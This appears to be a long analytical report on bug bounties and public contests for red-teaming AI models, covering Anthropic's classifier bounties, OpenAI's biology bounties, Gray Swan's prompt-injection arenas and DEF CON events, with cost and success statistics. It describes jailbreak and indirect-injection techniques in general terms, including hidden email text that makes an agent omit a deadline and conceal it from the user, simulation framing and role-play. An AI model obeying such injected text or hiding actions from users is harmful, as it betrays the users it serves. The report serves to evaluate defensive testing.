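The 3,000-hour figure is conservative. Sharma and colleagues' average estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The chance of finding nothing falls to 28% at 4,720 hours and ranges from 42% to 13% across the interval. The estimates may be too high because they rely partly on testers' self-reported hours.

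The rate is even less certain than the hours because it comes from one success. Its 95% confidence interval runs from one success per 146,000 hours to one per 660 hours. At the lower rate, 3,000 hours would almost always produce no successes, while at the higher rate this would happen only 1% of the time. Counting the borderline jailbreak as a success would double the demo's rate and cut the chance of no successes in 3,000 hours from 44% to 20%.

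The calculation also treats all hours as equal, which they probably weren't. All four winners finished in the last two days of the seven-day demo, which would happen less than 1% of the time if success were equally likely each day. More likely, progress builds up over time. Anthropic estimates that each winner needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Demo participants averaged about 11 hours each, while the invited testers averaged between 16 and 26. If nobody succeeds in under 33 hours, the number of people who keep going that long is more useful than the total hours, and developers that report only the total leave it out.

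If Anthropic had closed the demo after five days, both tests would have ended with no universal jailbreak.

### The later invitation-only rounds

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) opened another round through HackerOne, with rewards of up to $25,000. It invited earlier participants and accepted new applications, but kept the round private so that it could give timely feedback. Participants first tested the filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and on May 22 Anthropic moved them to a new round with Claude Opus 4.

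*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the filters. The first two guarded those same models, so their results probably include those rounds. The researchers call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to at least six of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Filters | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
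|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| The final 2026 system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

Testers had bypassed the first version by scattering a forbidden request through harmless text, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. A filter that reads both sides of the conversation catches more of these attacks. The final system adds a low-compute check of the model's internal activity, which sends suspicious conversations to a stronger filter.

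Cunningham and colleagues call the final system the most robust of the four. It may be, but one vulnerability in 198,000 queries is weak evidence. If the system were no better than the version before it, we would expect testers to find 1.7 vulnerabilities in that many queries, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even at the first version's rate, that chance would be 12%. Pooling the three later versions gives better evidence that the redesign helped. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the first version's rate.

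Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two versions, replacing four of the eight questions and giving testers sample questions with the grading lists. It raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. These changes should have made each query more productive, so the rates may understate how much the later filters improved. However, the new questions could have been harder.

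The absence of a universal jailbreak in the final test is also weak evidence. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the test. At the demo's rate, they would have had a 63% chance of finding none in that time. The result rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours.

The result also depends on what "universal" means. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions. The one high-risk vulnerability seems to meet that definition, since it worked on at least six of the eight questions. But they judge the results by a stricter test, requiring an attack to work on all eight, and so report that nobody found a universal jailbreak.

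### Who tested the 2026 system?

Cunningham and colleagues' description shows that the testers who did the 1,700 hours of red teaming on the new system came through the HackerOne bounty, although Anthropic says in its announcement that "we conducted" it, which sounds like work by employees. The testers had API access, reported how long each attack took to develop, and earned more for attacks that got more questions answered. The researchers don't say how many testers there were or what experience they had.

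These testers were therefore an open crowd with selective entry, much like the 183 in the first test. Two Anthropic employees also attacked the filters, and government institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI tested various versions. However, the counts in the table appear to cover only the bounty.

Nobody in the bounty found an attack that got the third version to answer all eight questions, despite 569,000 queries. According to a footnote in the same paper, expert testers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many hours the experts spent or what they knew about the filters, so their success may reflect better tools or access as much as skill. Still, it is direct evidence that a large bounty can miss universal jailbreaks, and the final system could have some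 too.

### What the testers earned

Bounties in 2025 ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, according to Anthropic's safeguards report. By the report's calculation, a skilled tester who finds a high-quality universal jailbreak in 50 hours earns $520 an hour.

Only the winner earns that much. If the crowd finds one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, as in the demo, $26,000 works out to an average of $7 an hour. The professionals in Lin and colleagues' trial earned about $200 an hour regardless of what they found. One of them would need a 38% chance of winning the full $26,000 for 50 hours of jailbreaking to pay as well.

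Anthropic actually paid more than $7 an hour because it also rewarded lesser successes. It paid $55,000 in prizes for the demo, or about $15 per hour of testing. The first test cost about $20 an hour, if the average estimate of 4,720 hours is right. Both hourly figures exclude the cost of Anthropic's own work and HackerOne's fees.

Such cheap labour appeals to developers, but people with better options may stay away or sell what they find to someone else. Anthropic planned to watch for both problems by counting active testers and monitoring black markets for jailbreaks. It said it might raise its bounty if universal jailbreaks turned out to be worth more.

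### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI began similar tests in July 2025. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk to attack ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI invited a list of biology red-teamers it already trusted and also considered new applicants, who had to give their affiliation, track record and a 150-word plan.

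The main prize was $25,000 for the first person to find a single prompt that, pasted into a new chat, would get the model to answer all ten questions. The first team to do this with several prompts would receive $10,000. OpenAI could also make smaller awards for partial successes.

| Announced | Model | Questions | Reward for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 |
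| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 5 | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until July 27 | Not announced | $50,000 |

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept both prizes but required that the winning prompt not trigger moderation. An attack that triggers moderation is less useful to a real attacker, because OpenAI might close their account. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five and dropped the $10,000 prize. It covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex.

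Fewer questions probably made the prize easier to win. If a prompt has an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, it works on all ten 11% of the time and on all five 33% of the time. But the choice of questions could matter more than the number. In Anthropic's first test, the easiest question was jailbroken in at least seven times as many reports as the hardest.

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the series into a standing private programme. Applicants can join at any time, and researchers who applied to the GPT-5.5 round don't have to apply again. A standing programme suits a task that takes weeks to learn, because testers can use what they learned on one model when testing the next. OpenAI also doubled the reward for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

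OpenAI's standard is stricter than Anthropic's in one way, because a single prompt must work on every question. The entrant in Anthropic's demo who had to adapt a jailbreak from question to question came close to qualifying there, but would not have qualified for OpenAI's main prize. The two companies' counts of universal jailbreaks would therefore not be comparable even if both published them.

In the first three rounds, the non-disclosure agreement that participants must sign explicitly covered prompts, answers, findings and communications. Keeping a working prompt secret makes sense, at least until OpenAI has blocked it, but secrecy about findings makes the bounty hard for outsiders to interpret. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's testing, has a long section on safeguards. That section covers automated attacks, testing by four private organisations and work with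 the UK's AI Security Institute, but gives no results from the biology bounties.

The announcements give the prizes on offer but not how many people took part, how long they worked or whether anyone won. If nobody has won, the safeguards could be strong or few people may have tried, and if somebody has, OpenAI may have fixed the problem within days. The higher reward is consistent with any of these possibilities, because OpenAI might have raised it to attract more testers, to reflect a harder target or to account for the greater danger of jailbreaking a more capable model. OpenAI could publish the number of participants, the hours they worked and the awards without revealing any prompts, as Anthropic did for its first two tests.

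The bounty is also a small part of OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's automated attacks on GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 GPU hours. Even at $1 an hour, that would cost more than $700,000, the equivalent of 14 prizes of $50,000.

### What the public safety bounty pays for

Someone who isn't accepted into the biology programme can still report problems to OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March 2026, or to its security bounty for conventional flaws. The safety bounty mainly covers things that OpenAI's products do or let people do, and less what the models say. OpenAI lists several kinds of problem that qualify:

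- Hidden text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful.
- An OpenAI agent carries out forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale.
- A model reveals proprietary information, for example about its reasoning.
- A user gets around controls on automated accounts, or evades a suspension or ban.

A report of any other harmful action by an agent must show that material harm is plausible.

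OpenAI won't pay for general jailbreaks, such as one that makes the model use rude language or give information that anyone could find with a search engine. This keeps out many reports that would be easy to produce and of little use, but it also keeps out some serious ones. For instance, a jailbreak that makes a model help with a cyberattack is out of scope for the biology programme and normally for the public one too.

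OpenAI decides case by case whether to make an exception for flaws that create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition favours problems that behave like software bugs, and an outside tester can't easily know whether OpenAI has a discrete fix for a jailbreak. A researcher deciding whether to spend 50 hours on one would have little reason to expect payment.

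The number of jailbreaks reported to the public bounty is therefore weak evidence of how many the public could find. OpenAI opens agent and account problems to everyone, but the most dangerous jailbreaks only to people it has vetted. Anthropic leaves the public a narrower role in jailbreak testing. Since May 2025, it has accepted reports of universal jailbreaks that people find on social media and other public forums. Finding these requires no skill in attacking models, and Anthropic learns from the reports which attacks are already circulating.

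### What a first-finder prize teaches

When somebody wins a prize for the first universal jailbreak, the developer learns that its defences can fail completely and gets a working example to study. The time the winner took is a rough guide to the effort an attacker would need. The developer pays for these results only once. It learns much less if nobody wins, as the arithmetic above shows.

A prize for only the first finder gives later finders no reason to report their jailbreaks. Suppose that 20 testers each have a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak before the deadline. There is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds, and on average two do. With a single $25,000 prize, the developer pays at most $25,000 and each tester can expect about $1,100. If the developer paid every finder $25,000, it would spend $50,000 on average, but it could compare the attacks. One fix might stop two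 attacks that use the same method, whereas two different methods would suggest that there are probably more to find. Capture-recapture estimates also need this kind of overlap between finders.

Anthropic avoided this problem in its demo, partly by accident. Its announced prizes covered only two of the four winners, but the automatic grader recorded everyone who passed. Anthropic decided afterwards to pay the other two a total of $25,000. Participants couldn't have planned on that money, so it didn't affect how many of them kept trying.

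Partial successes can also go unreported. All 85 usable reports in Anthropic's first test fell short of a universal jailbreak. If the only prize had been for answering all ten questions, the testers would have had little reason to send them, and Anthropic would have learned less about which questions were weakest and how people could game its grading. OpenAI's discretionary awards may bring in some partial results, but testers can't tell in advance how much a partial result will earn.

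Developers lose less information in these tests than in a software bounty, because testers use the developer's own servers. Anthropic can study every query, including those from people who gave up, as it did with about 16,000 prompts from the first test. It trained new filters on variations of attacks from the earlier half of those prompts, and the success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to about 0.5%. But logs don't show what a tester was trying to do, and somebody has to pick out the successful attacks from hundreds of thousands of attempts.

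Testers also tend to stop once they have done enough to win. On the demo's sixth question, an answer needed 4 points to pass. Successful jailbreaks averaged 6.0, while a model without safeguards averaged 9.6. Anthropic thinks the gap is largely due to people moving on as soon as they passed. If so, the scores understate what a determined attacker could extract. To encourage testers to continue, Anthropic later added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least three-quarters of the unprotected model's detail.

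Another explanation for the missing detail is that some jailbreaks make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues used a set of difficult science questions to test two attacks that disguise both the request and the answer. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% right, but only 32% with one attack and 49% with the other. Under a prize that depends only on whether an answer passed, those two attacks would count as equally serious.

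A prize for universal jailbreaks gives testers little reason to look for a single answer that is dangerous by itself. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little help from a model, though it considers such threats less likely. A tester who found a single dangerous answer might get a small payment from either company, or nothing, and could reasonably decide it wasn't worth writing up.

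## Public contests to attack AI agents

Public contests to attack AI agents spread their money over many smaller prizes, and some have recorded thousands of successful attacks, whereas a prize for the first universal jailbreak produces few successes to study. Much of the published evidence comes from Gray Swan, a security company. On its Arena platform, members of the public compete for cash by trying to make models break their rules. Many of its contests are about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent act against its user.

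### Two contests in 2025

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest held in March and April 2025. Participants attacked agents by talking to them directly or by planting text in outside data. In one scenario, they had to get another patient's records from an agent working as a medical clerk. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest in late 2025 that covered only the second method, indirect prompt injection.

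| | Agent contest, spring 2025 | Injection contest, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per success | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |

In both contests, a little over 3% of attempts succeeded. The later contest used newer models but set attackers a harder task, since they usually had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and also hide it from the user. The similar success rates therefore don't show that models had stopped improving.

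The later contest's scenarios covered agents that use software tools, write code or operate a computer through screenshots. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and one of the emails contains the attacker's text. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. Participants could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to cause. They chose which scenarios and models to attack, but each participant saw the models under different random names, so a model's reputation couldn't influence the choice.

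Real attackers would know less about the conversation than the contestants did. Dziemian and colleagues also asked vendors to turn off any filters they normally run alongside a model. The successful attacks are therefore evidence of weaknesses in the models, but only indirect evidence of weaknesses in finished products.

Two automatic judges determined whether an attack succeeded. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, including whether the message revealed the attack. An attack needed a high score on each criterion. Most scenarios used both judges, and nine used only one. Participants could test an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging, and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts.

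In the spring contest, participants could appeal a verdict to experts at the British and American government institutes. Participants have no reason to appeal a mistake in their favor, so appeals are likely to correct only the verdicts that wrongly rejected an attack, which tends to raise the count of successful attacks.

To remove duplicates from the later contest, the researchers computed a short fingerprint of each attack's text and deleted repeats with the same fingerprint, model and scenario. This removes only exact copies, because changing even a comma produces a new fingerprint. The same text also counts again when it works on a second model. The total of 8,648 attacks therefore includes many near-copies.

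### Fifty people did most of the work

The 50 most active participants, about a ninth of the total, accounted for about 88% of the attempts, submissions and successes. They averaged roughly 150 successes each, compared with two or three for everyone else.

The most general attacks came from even fewer people. The researchers used software to group successful attacks with nearly the same wording, then looked for groups that worked in at least three scenarios. They found five such groups, and four of them each came from a single person, a different one for each group. The largest group contained 63 near-identical attacks that presented the agent's situation as a simulation, and it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine of the 13 models.

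Without that one person, the contest would have missed its most general attack. A contest with a random half of the 464 people would have had an even chance of missing it, and only about a 6% chance of including all four people who each found a family of attacks that nobody else found. A large crowd was useful here mainly because nobody knew in advance who those four people would be.

An attack that only one participant found wasn't necessarily hard to find. Gray Swan's general rules in June 2025 barred participants from sharing attacks until it had awarded the prizes, so good ideas couldn't easily spread. The ban also makes overlap between participants more informative, since they had less opportunity to copy one another. Nine people contributed to the fifth family, perhaps because they already knew the same public technique.

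These counts allow a rough estimate of how many families the crowd missed. Four families had one finder and none had exactly two, so the basic Chao2 formula would divide by zero. A corrected version estimates the number missed as Q₁(Q₁ − 1) / (2(Q₂ + 1)), where Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of families with exactly one and exactly two finders. This gives 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 missed families, or 11 in total with the five the contest found. Five families are too few for a precise estimate, and a different similarity threshold would have produced a different number of families.

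### What $40,000 bought

The price of a finding depends on what counts as a finding. The researchers kept up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, for a total of 2,679. That is about seven per combination, which implies that participants broke roughly 380 combinations.

| What counts as one finding | Number | Prize money per finding |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 8,648 | About $4.60 |
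| Combination of model and scenario broken at least once | About 380 | About $105 |
| Strategy in the researchers' list | 27 | About $1,480 |
| Widely working family of attacks | 5 | $8,000 |

Participants broke the average combination of model and scenario about 23 times, so each distinct flaw cost more than $4.60. For a developer that only wants to know which of its models fail in which scenarios, about 96% of the successes are repeats. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may have used a single strategy for many attempts, but they kept these attempts because they saw no clearly right way to remove them.

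The figure of $1,480 per strategy depends on how broadly the researchers defined a strategy. A language model labeled the submissions, producing more than 150,000 descriptions of strategies. Software grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, which another model and the researchers reduced to 27 strategies. Counting each cluster as a strategy would have given a figure of $40. Many of the 27, such as claiming urgency or pretending to be someone in authority, were also well known before the contest, so the prize money didn't pay for their discovery.

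The labels are also poor predictors of whether an attack will work. The average attempt used about four strategies. For 24 of the 27 strategies, attempts that used the strategy succeeded 3.0% to 4.3% of the time, close to the average for all attempts. Success probably depends on details that the list leaves out, so a developer that trained its model against all 27 strategies might still miss those details.

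All four prices exclude Gray Swan's staff costs, the cost of running the agents and most of the participants' effort. If each attempt took three minutes, the participants worked about 13,600 hours for less than $3 an hour.

Near-identical attacks can mislead a developer that trains on them. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research in which training on more prompt injections left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may contain one attack repeated many times. The number of attacks a contest collects is therefore a poor measure of what a developer can learn from it.

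### Why the successes kept coming

For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts. This looks very different from the slowdown that Brady and colleagues described in software testing, and might seem to show that the contest had barely begun to find the models' flaws.

A simpler explanation for the growth is that participants could keep reusing attacks that worked. Brady and colleagues' theory assumes that bugs get fixed, but nobody fixed the models during the contest. If an attack template works 5% of the time, 1,000 attempts with small variations will produce about 50 successes, and another 1,000 will produce about 50 more, even if the participant has learned nothing new. The organisers also released the scenarios in waves, which gave participants new targets for old templates.

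Some of the curves did become steeper partway through. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found an effective attack and then reused it. They also say, rightly, that the steady growth confirms that even robust models remain vulnerable under sustained pressure. But a developer deciding whether to extend a contest needs to know how often new families of attack are appearing. Plotting the number of families, rather than successes, against attempts would help to show this. If no new family had appeared in the last 100,000 attempts, more weeks of the same contest would probably add little.

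### Which attacks carry over to other models

In the contest, about one in 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, compared with about one in 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then reran the 2,679 selected attacks on every model that could handle them. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked 44 to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, worked on Opus.

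Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that get past strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. But the pattern could also arise if all the attacks exploit the same kind of weakness and models differ mainly in how persuasive an attack has to be. An attack persuasive enough to beat Opus would then usually beat a weaker model too, while the reverse would seldom be true. Skill may also play a part, since the people who beat Opus were probably among the best in the contest.

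If a few people wrote most of the 44 attacks from a few templates, the attacks are weaker evidence than 44 independent ones would be. Participants could also adapt an attack from one model to another during the contest, which would increase the overlap. But Zou and colleagues had found the same tendency in the spring with a different set of models, so the general pattern is fairly well supported.

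A developer of a robust model therefore learns little from most of the attacks in a contest, because they were found on weaker models. The selected attacks included 344 that had succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 that had succeeded against Opus. The developer of a weaker model benefits more, because it can rerun attacks that others found on stronger models and expect many of them to work, without paying for its own contest.

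Old attacks are less useful for judging a new model. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, resisted 84% of the selected attacks, compared with 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model may well be more robust, but participants had no chance to adapt their attacks to it.

Attacks that succeeded once often failed when rerun on the same model, though at least half of the successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again. Many of the contest's successes might not have qualified for a bounty under OpenAI's rule that a hijack must work at least half the time.

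### People and automated attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared human attackers with automated methods on the same targets. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Some defences added instructions to the prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, and others filtered text or ran hidden checks.

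The researchers designed attacks that adapt to the defence. In one method, a language model proposes several attacks, software tries and scores them, and the model then improves the most promising ones. In another, the attacking model learns from its scores through reinforcement learning. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence, MetaSecAlign, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of the adaptive ones.

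They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They could compare the participants with the automated search on 29 scenarios.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, with up to 800 queries per scenario | 69% |
| The other two participants who tried all 29 | Less than 69% |

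The crowd clearly did best, but hundreds of people may have tried each scenario, while the search had one run. If each run had an independent 69% chance of breaking any given scenario, two runs would break 90% of scenarios and four would break 99%. Real runs would gain less, because some scenarios are harder than others, so a search that fails on a scenario once is more likely to fail on it again. Nasr and colleagues still expect several runs to help significantly.

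Individuals and the search nearly tied. The best person beat the search by about two scenarios, and the search beat the other two people who tried every scenario. People also varied their effort from one scenario to the next. But participants didn't know which defences they faced, while the search received the filters' confidence scores, so the comparison probably understates what well-informed people could do.

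The contest provides better evidence of whether someone can break a defence than of how much the defence helps. Participants hijacked Gemini 2.5 Flash in 44% of submissions with one defence in place, compared with 29% without it. The defence itself is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Perhaps the people who attempted the defended version were more skilled, or had practised on the undefended one first.

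Automated attackers have improved since then. *GPT-Red* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained for red teaming through self-play, because its existing methods couldn't keep up with its models' growing abilities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour et al., 2026) describes how Gray Swan used its automated attacker, Shade, on Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection AI.

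The tests of Beam again show how much more an adaptive attacker can find than a fixed attack. In the company's own tests, one fixed injection message hijacked Beam in 3 to 4% of cases, and a short warning in the agent's instructions cut this to 0.3% or less. Shade could adapt its attack over up to 200 attempts per scenario. Few attempts worked, but at least one did in most scenarios. Even if each attempt had only a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker with 200 attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The two sets of tests also used different scenarios, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to adaptation alone.

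Shade's training included attack techniques from the Arena. A contest can therefore stay useful after it ends, because a developer can test every new model with software trained on the participants' attacks. This training also makes later comparisons between people and software harder to interpret. Software trained on last year's contest may do well this year by repeating human ideas, and might do badly without a supply of new ones. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks their own search produced. If that is still typical, people can contribute most by finding attacks unlike those already in the training data, but a contest that pays for every success doesn't specifically reward such attacks.

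### What the prizes encourage

For the spring 2025 contest, the rules for Gray Swan's *agent red teaming* challenge included several kinds of prize:

- One prize counted only the first 15,000 successes.
- The first person to achieve every goal in a wave on a given model earned $300.
- The first 50 newcomers to succeed earned $100 each.
- The 20 people who found the most cases of a model refusing a harmless request earned $500 each, but each person's cases had to be meaningfully different from one another.

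Scoring participants by their number of successful attacks encourages them to reuse old ones. Suppose a participant has a template that works once in 20 attempts and takes two minutes to adapt to each new target, so it produces one success every 40 minutes on average. Suppose also that a new idea would take ten hours to develop, with a 50% chance of working, and would yield only one success if it worked. Reusing the template would then produce 30 times as many successes per hour.

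Counting successes has some benefit for developers. A new template can succeed many times, so counting rewards people who find attacks that work widely, like the one that broke 21 scenarios. But it also rewards them for reusing an attack they have already found.

Speed prizes favour people who arrive with attacks that already work. Someone who needs two weeks to understand an unfamiliar agent may find that the prizes have gone. The $300 prize partly offsets this by rewarding people who persist with hard targets, since a participant must break all nine targets to win it. However, only one person can win it for each model and wave.

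Nasr and colleagues rewarded short attacks to encourage participants to keep improving them. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens it used (a token is a word or part of a word), and the shortest successful attack on each challenge earned $200. Length has little effect on total points, because cutting an attack from 200 tokens to 100 adds 100 points, while breaking another challenge with a 200-token attack adds 4,800. The $200 prizes give participants more reason to shorten their attacks, since an attack one word shorter than the current leader's can take the prize.

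Developers can learn from this trimming because a short attack shows which words make it succeed. But trimming also produces many versions of one attack. A prize for the shortest attack gives people little reason to submit long or elaborate ones that exploit a different weakness, even though real attackers can often hide as much text as they like in a web page.

The prize for unnecessary refusals is the only one in the list that explicitly required different findings. Requiring this for attacks would take much more checking. If a person needed five minutes to compare each of the late-2025 contest's 8,648 successes with earlier ones, the job would take about 720 hours and, at $50 an hour, cost $36,000, nearly as much as the prizes. Software that groups similar attacks could reduce the work, but participants would then have a reason to make old attacks look new.

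Judges can reward originality when there are few entries. Gray Swan's *def con 33* contest offered four prizes of $250 for the attacks that a panel found most interesting, and explicitly gave no advantage to speed. Such a prize depends on the judges' taste, but it gives participants no reason to submit the same idea repeatedly.

### The 2026 contests

Gray Swan repeated the injection contest in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to Abdulhamid and colleagues. Regular contests give participants a reason to keep practising, and they help developers because attacks go out of date as models change.

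In October, Gray Swan launched its largest contest yet, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that new scenarios would appear each week until November 2. The targets are agents with the surrounding software that companies use in real products, which addresses one objection to the 2025 results. The rules require a human participant to direct each agent, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't.

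The prize pool is 7.5 times that of the late-2025 contest. The extra money makes more sense as payment for harder work than for more successes, because at $4.60 each it would pay for about 65,000, far more than any developer could study one by one. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that in the first Arena contest, in 2024, clever participants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. Models have since become more robust, and attacking an agent takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot.

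Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. The Arena's online community still has about 15,000 members, but he says it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep people involved. Gray Swan sells testing, so it has an interest in presenting good testers as scarce. Even so, his account fits the 2025 results, in which 50 people did most of the work in a contest open to the public.

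Gray Swan tries to develop new testers with rewards other than prize money. Its *proving ground* sets weekly challenges that build a public record of each participant's skill, and the best performers can be invited to do paid testing work. The company also runs private contests in which vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models that have no guardrails. Strong participants can thus become contractors, as Cathedral's and Hacktron's researchers did at OpenAI.

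The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. A company hiring security contractors would probably not have considered this person, and a contest that requires more technical preparation may not attract similar entrants.

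## What crowdworkers, event visitors and ordinary users find

Developers have also asked people with no security background to look for failures, partly in the hope that they notice things specialists overlook. No published study has given both groups the same model and instructions, so the evidence comes from separate exercises that differed in many ways.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 Americans to talk to AI assistants and "make the AI behave badly". 307 of them came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour. The other 17 came from the freelancing site Upwork and earned $20 an hour. Anthropic didn't know what expertise any of them had.

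The crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on models of several sizes, with and without safety training, and rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful. At the Mechanical Turk rates, each attack cost $1.50 to $1.90, and each successful one cost about $4 to $5. Gray Swan's late-2025 contest paid a similar amount, $4.60 in prize money per success, although the models in that contest were much harder to attack.

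As in that contest, about 50 people produced most of the attacks (roughly 80%). They were paid per set, so they had a reason to hurry. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term for X starting with the letter Y, which can generate hundreds of attacks with little thought.

Reviewers then labelled 1,000 of the attacks by topic. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent misconduct such as lying and cheating, and bullying. Attacks that sought help with lying or cheating succeeded more often than the other four kinds, perhaps because they were subtler. A map of all the attacks, grouped by similarity, showed small clusters that a developer might not have thought to test, including animal abuse and well-disguised misinformation. Reviewers often chose the label "Other", so a list of harms written in advance would have missed some of what the crowd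 tried.

The crowd also missed some kinds of attack. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for harmful programs, although the models' training data included Python code. In informal tests, Anthropic staff got the model to play a malicious character, for example by asking it to enter "4chan mode". This kind of attack was also missing from the crowd's data.

The crowd had less opportunity to find role-play, so this isn't clear evidence of an insider advantage. Staff used it against models trained with human feedback, and only about a fifth of the crowd's attacks targeted those models. A year later, role-play was among the most successful strategies at a public event, so it didn't require inside knowledge, though it may have become better known by then.

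People also disagreed about which attacks had worked. Three reviewers rated each of the 1,000 attacks on the same five-point scale the attacker had used. Agreement among the reviewers and the attacker was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised it to 0.49. Different judges could therefore have produced a noticeably different success rate from the same conversations.

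### DEF CON 2023: points for quick successes

The Generative Red Team Challenge at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023 was much larger. *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' summary of the data, reports 2,244 participants, including 220 students whom one organiser had flown in. Eight organisations supplied models. Each participant had 50 minutes with a model chosen at random, according to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*.

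Participants chose from 21 tasks, such as getting the model to reveal a hidden credit card number, make an arithmetic error or invent a law. They submitted a conversation when they thought they had completed a task, and earned points if a grader accepted it. Graders accepted 42% of all submissions (2,702 of 6,384) and 81% of those from the three winners (58 of 72), which suggests that skill mattered even in short, simple tasks.

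ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that the chatbots were fairly hard to trick into breaking their rules but easy to trick into saying false things. Participants succeeded 76% of the time when they tried to get faulty arithmetic from a model, 61% when they tried to make it describe invented places as real, and 45% when they tried to get legal misinformation.

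The methods that worked best looked much like ordinary use. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the organisers' summary, which lists role-play, requests for a story and speaking with authority on a subject. A user who confidently states a mistaken belief may get the model to agree without intending an attack. People without security training are well placed to find this kind of failure because they cause it by talking normally, while a specialist looking for ways around a filter might not think it worth reporting.

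But developers found the results hard to use. Some of the models had little safety training while others had extra filters, and the published data didn't show which company's model had produced which answer. In *Generative Red Team 3*, its announcement of a later event, AI Village acknowledges that the findings from the first two events were in formats that developers couldn't easily use at scale.

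### DEF CON 2024: reports of documented flaws

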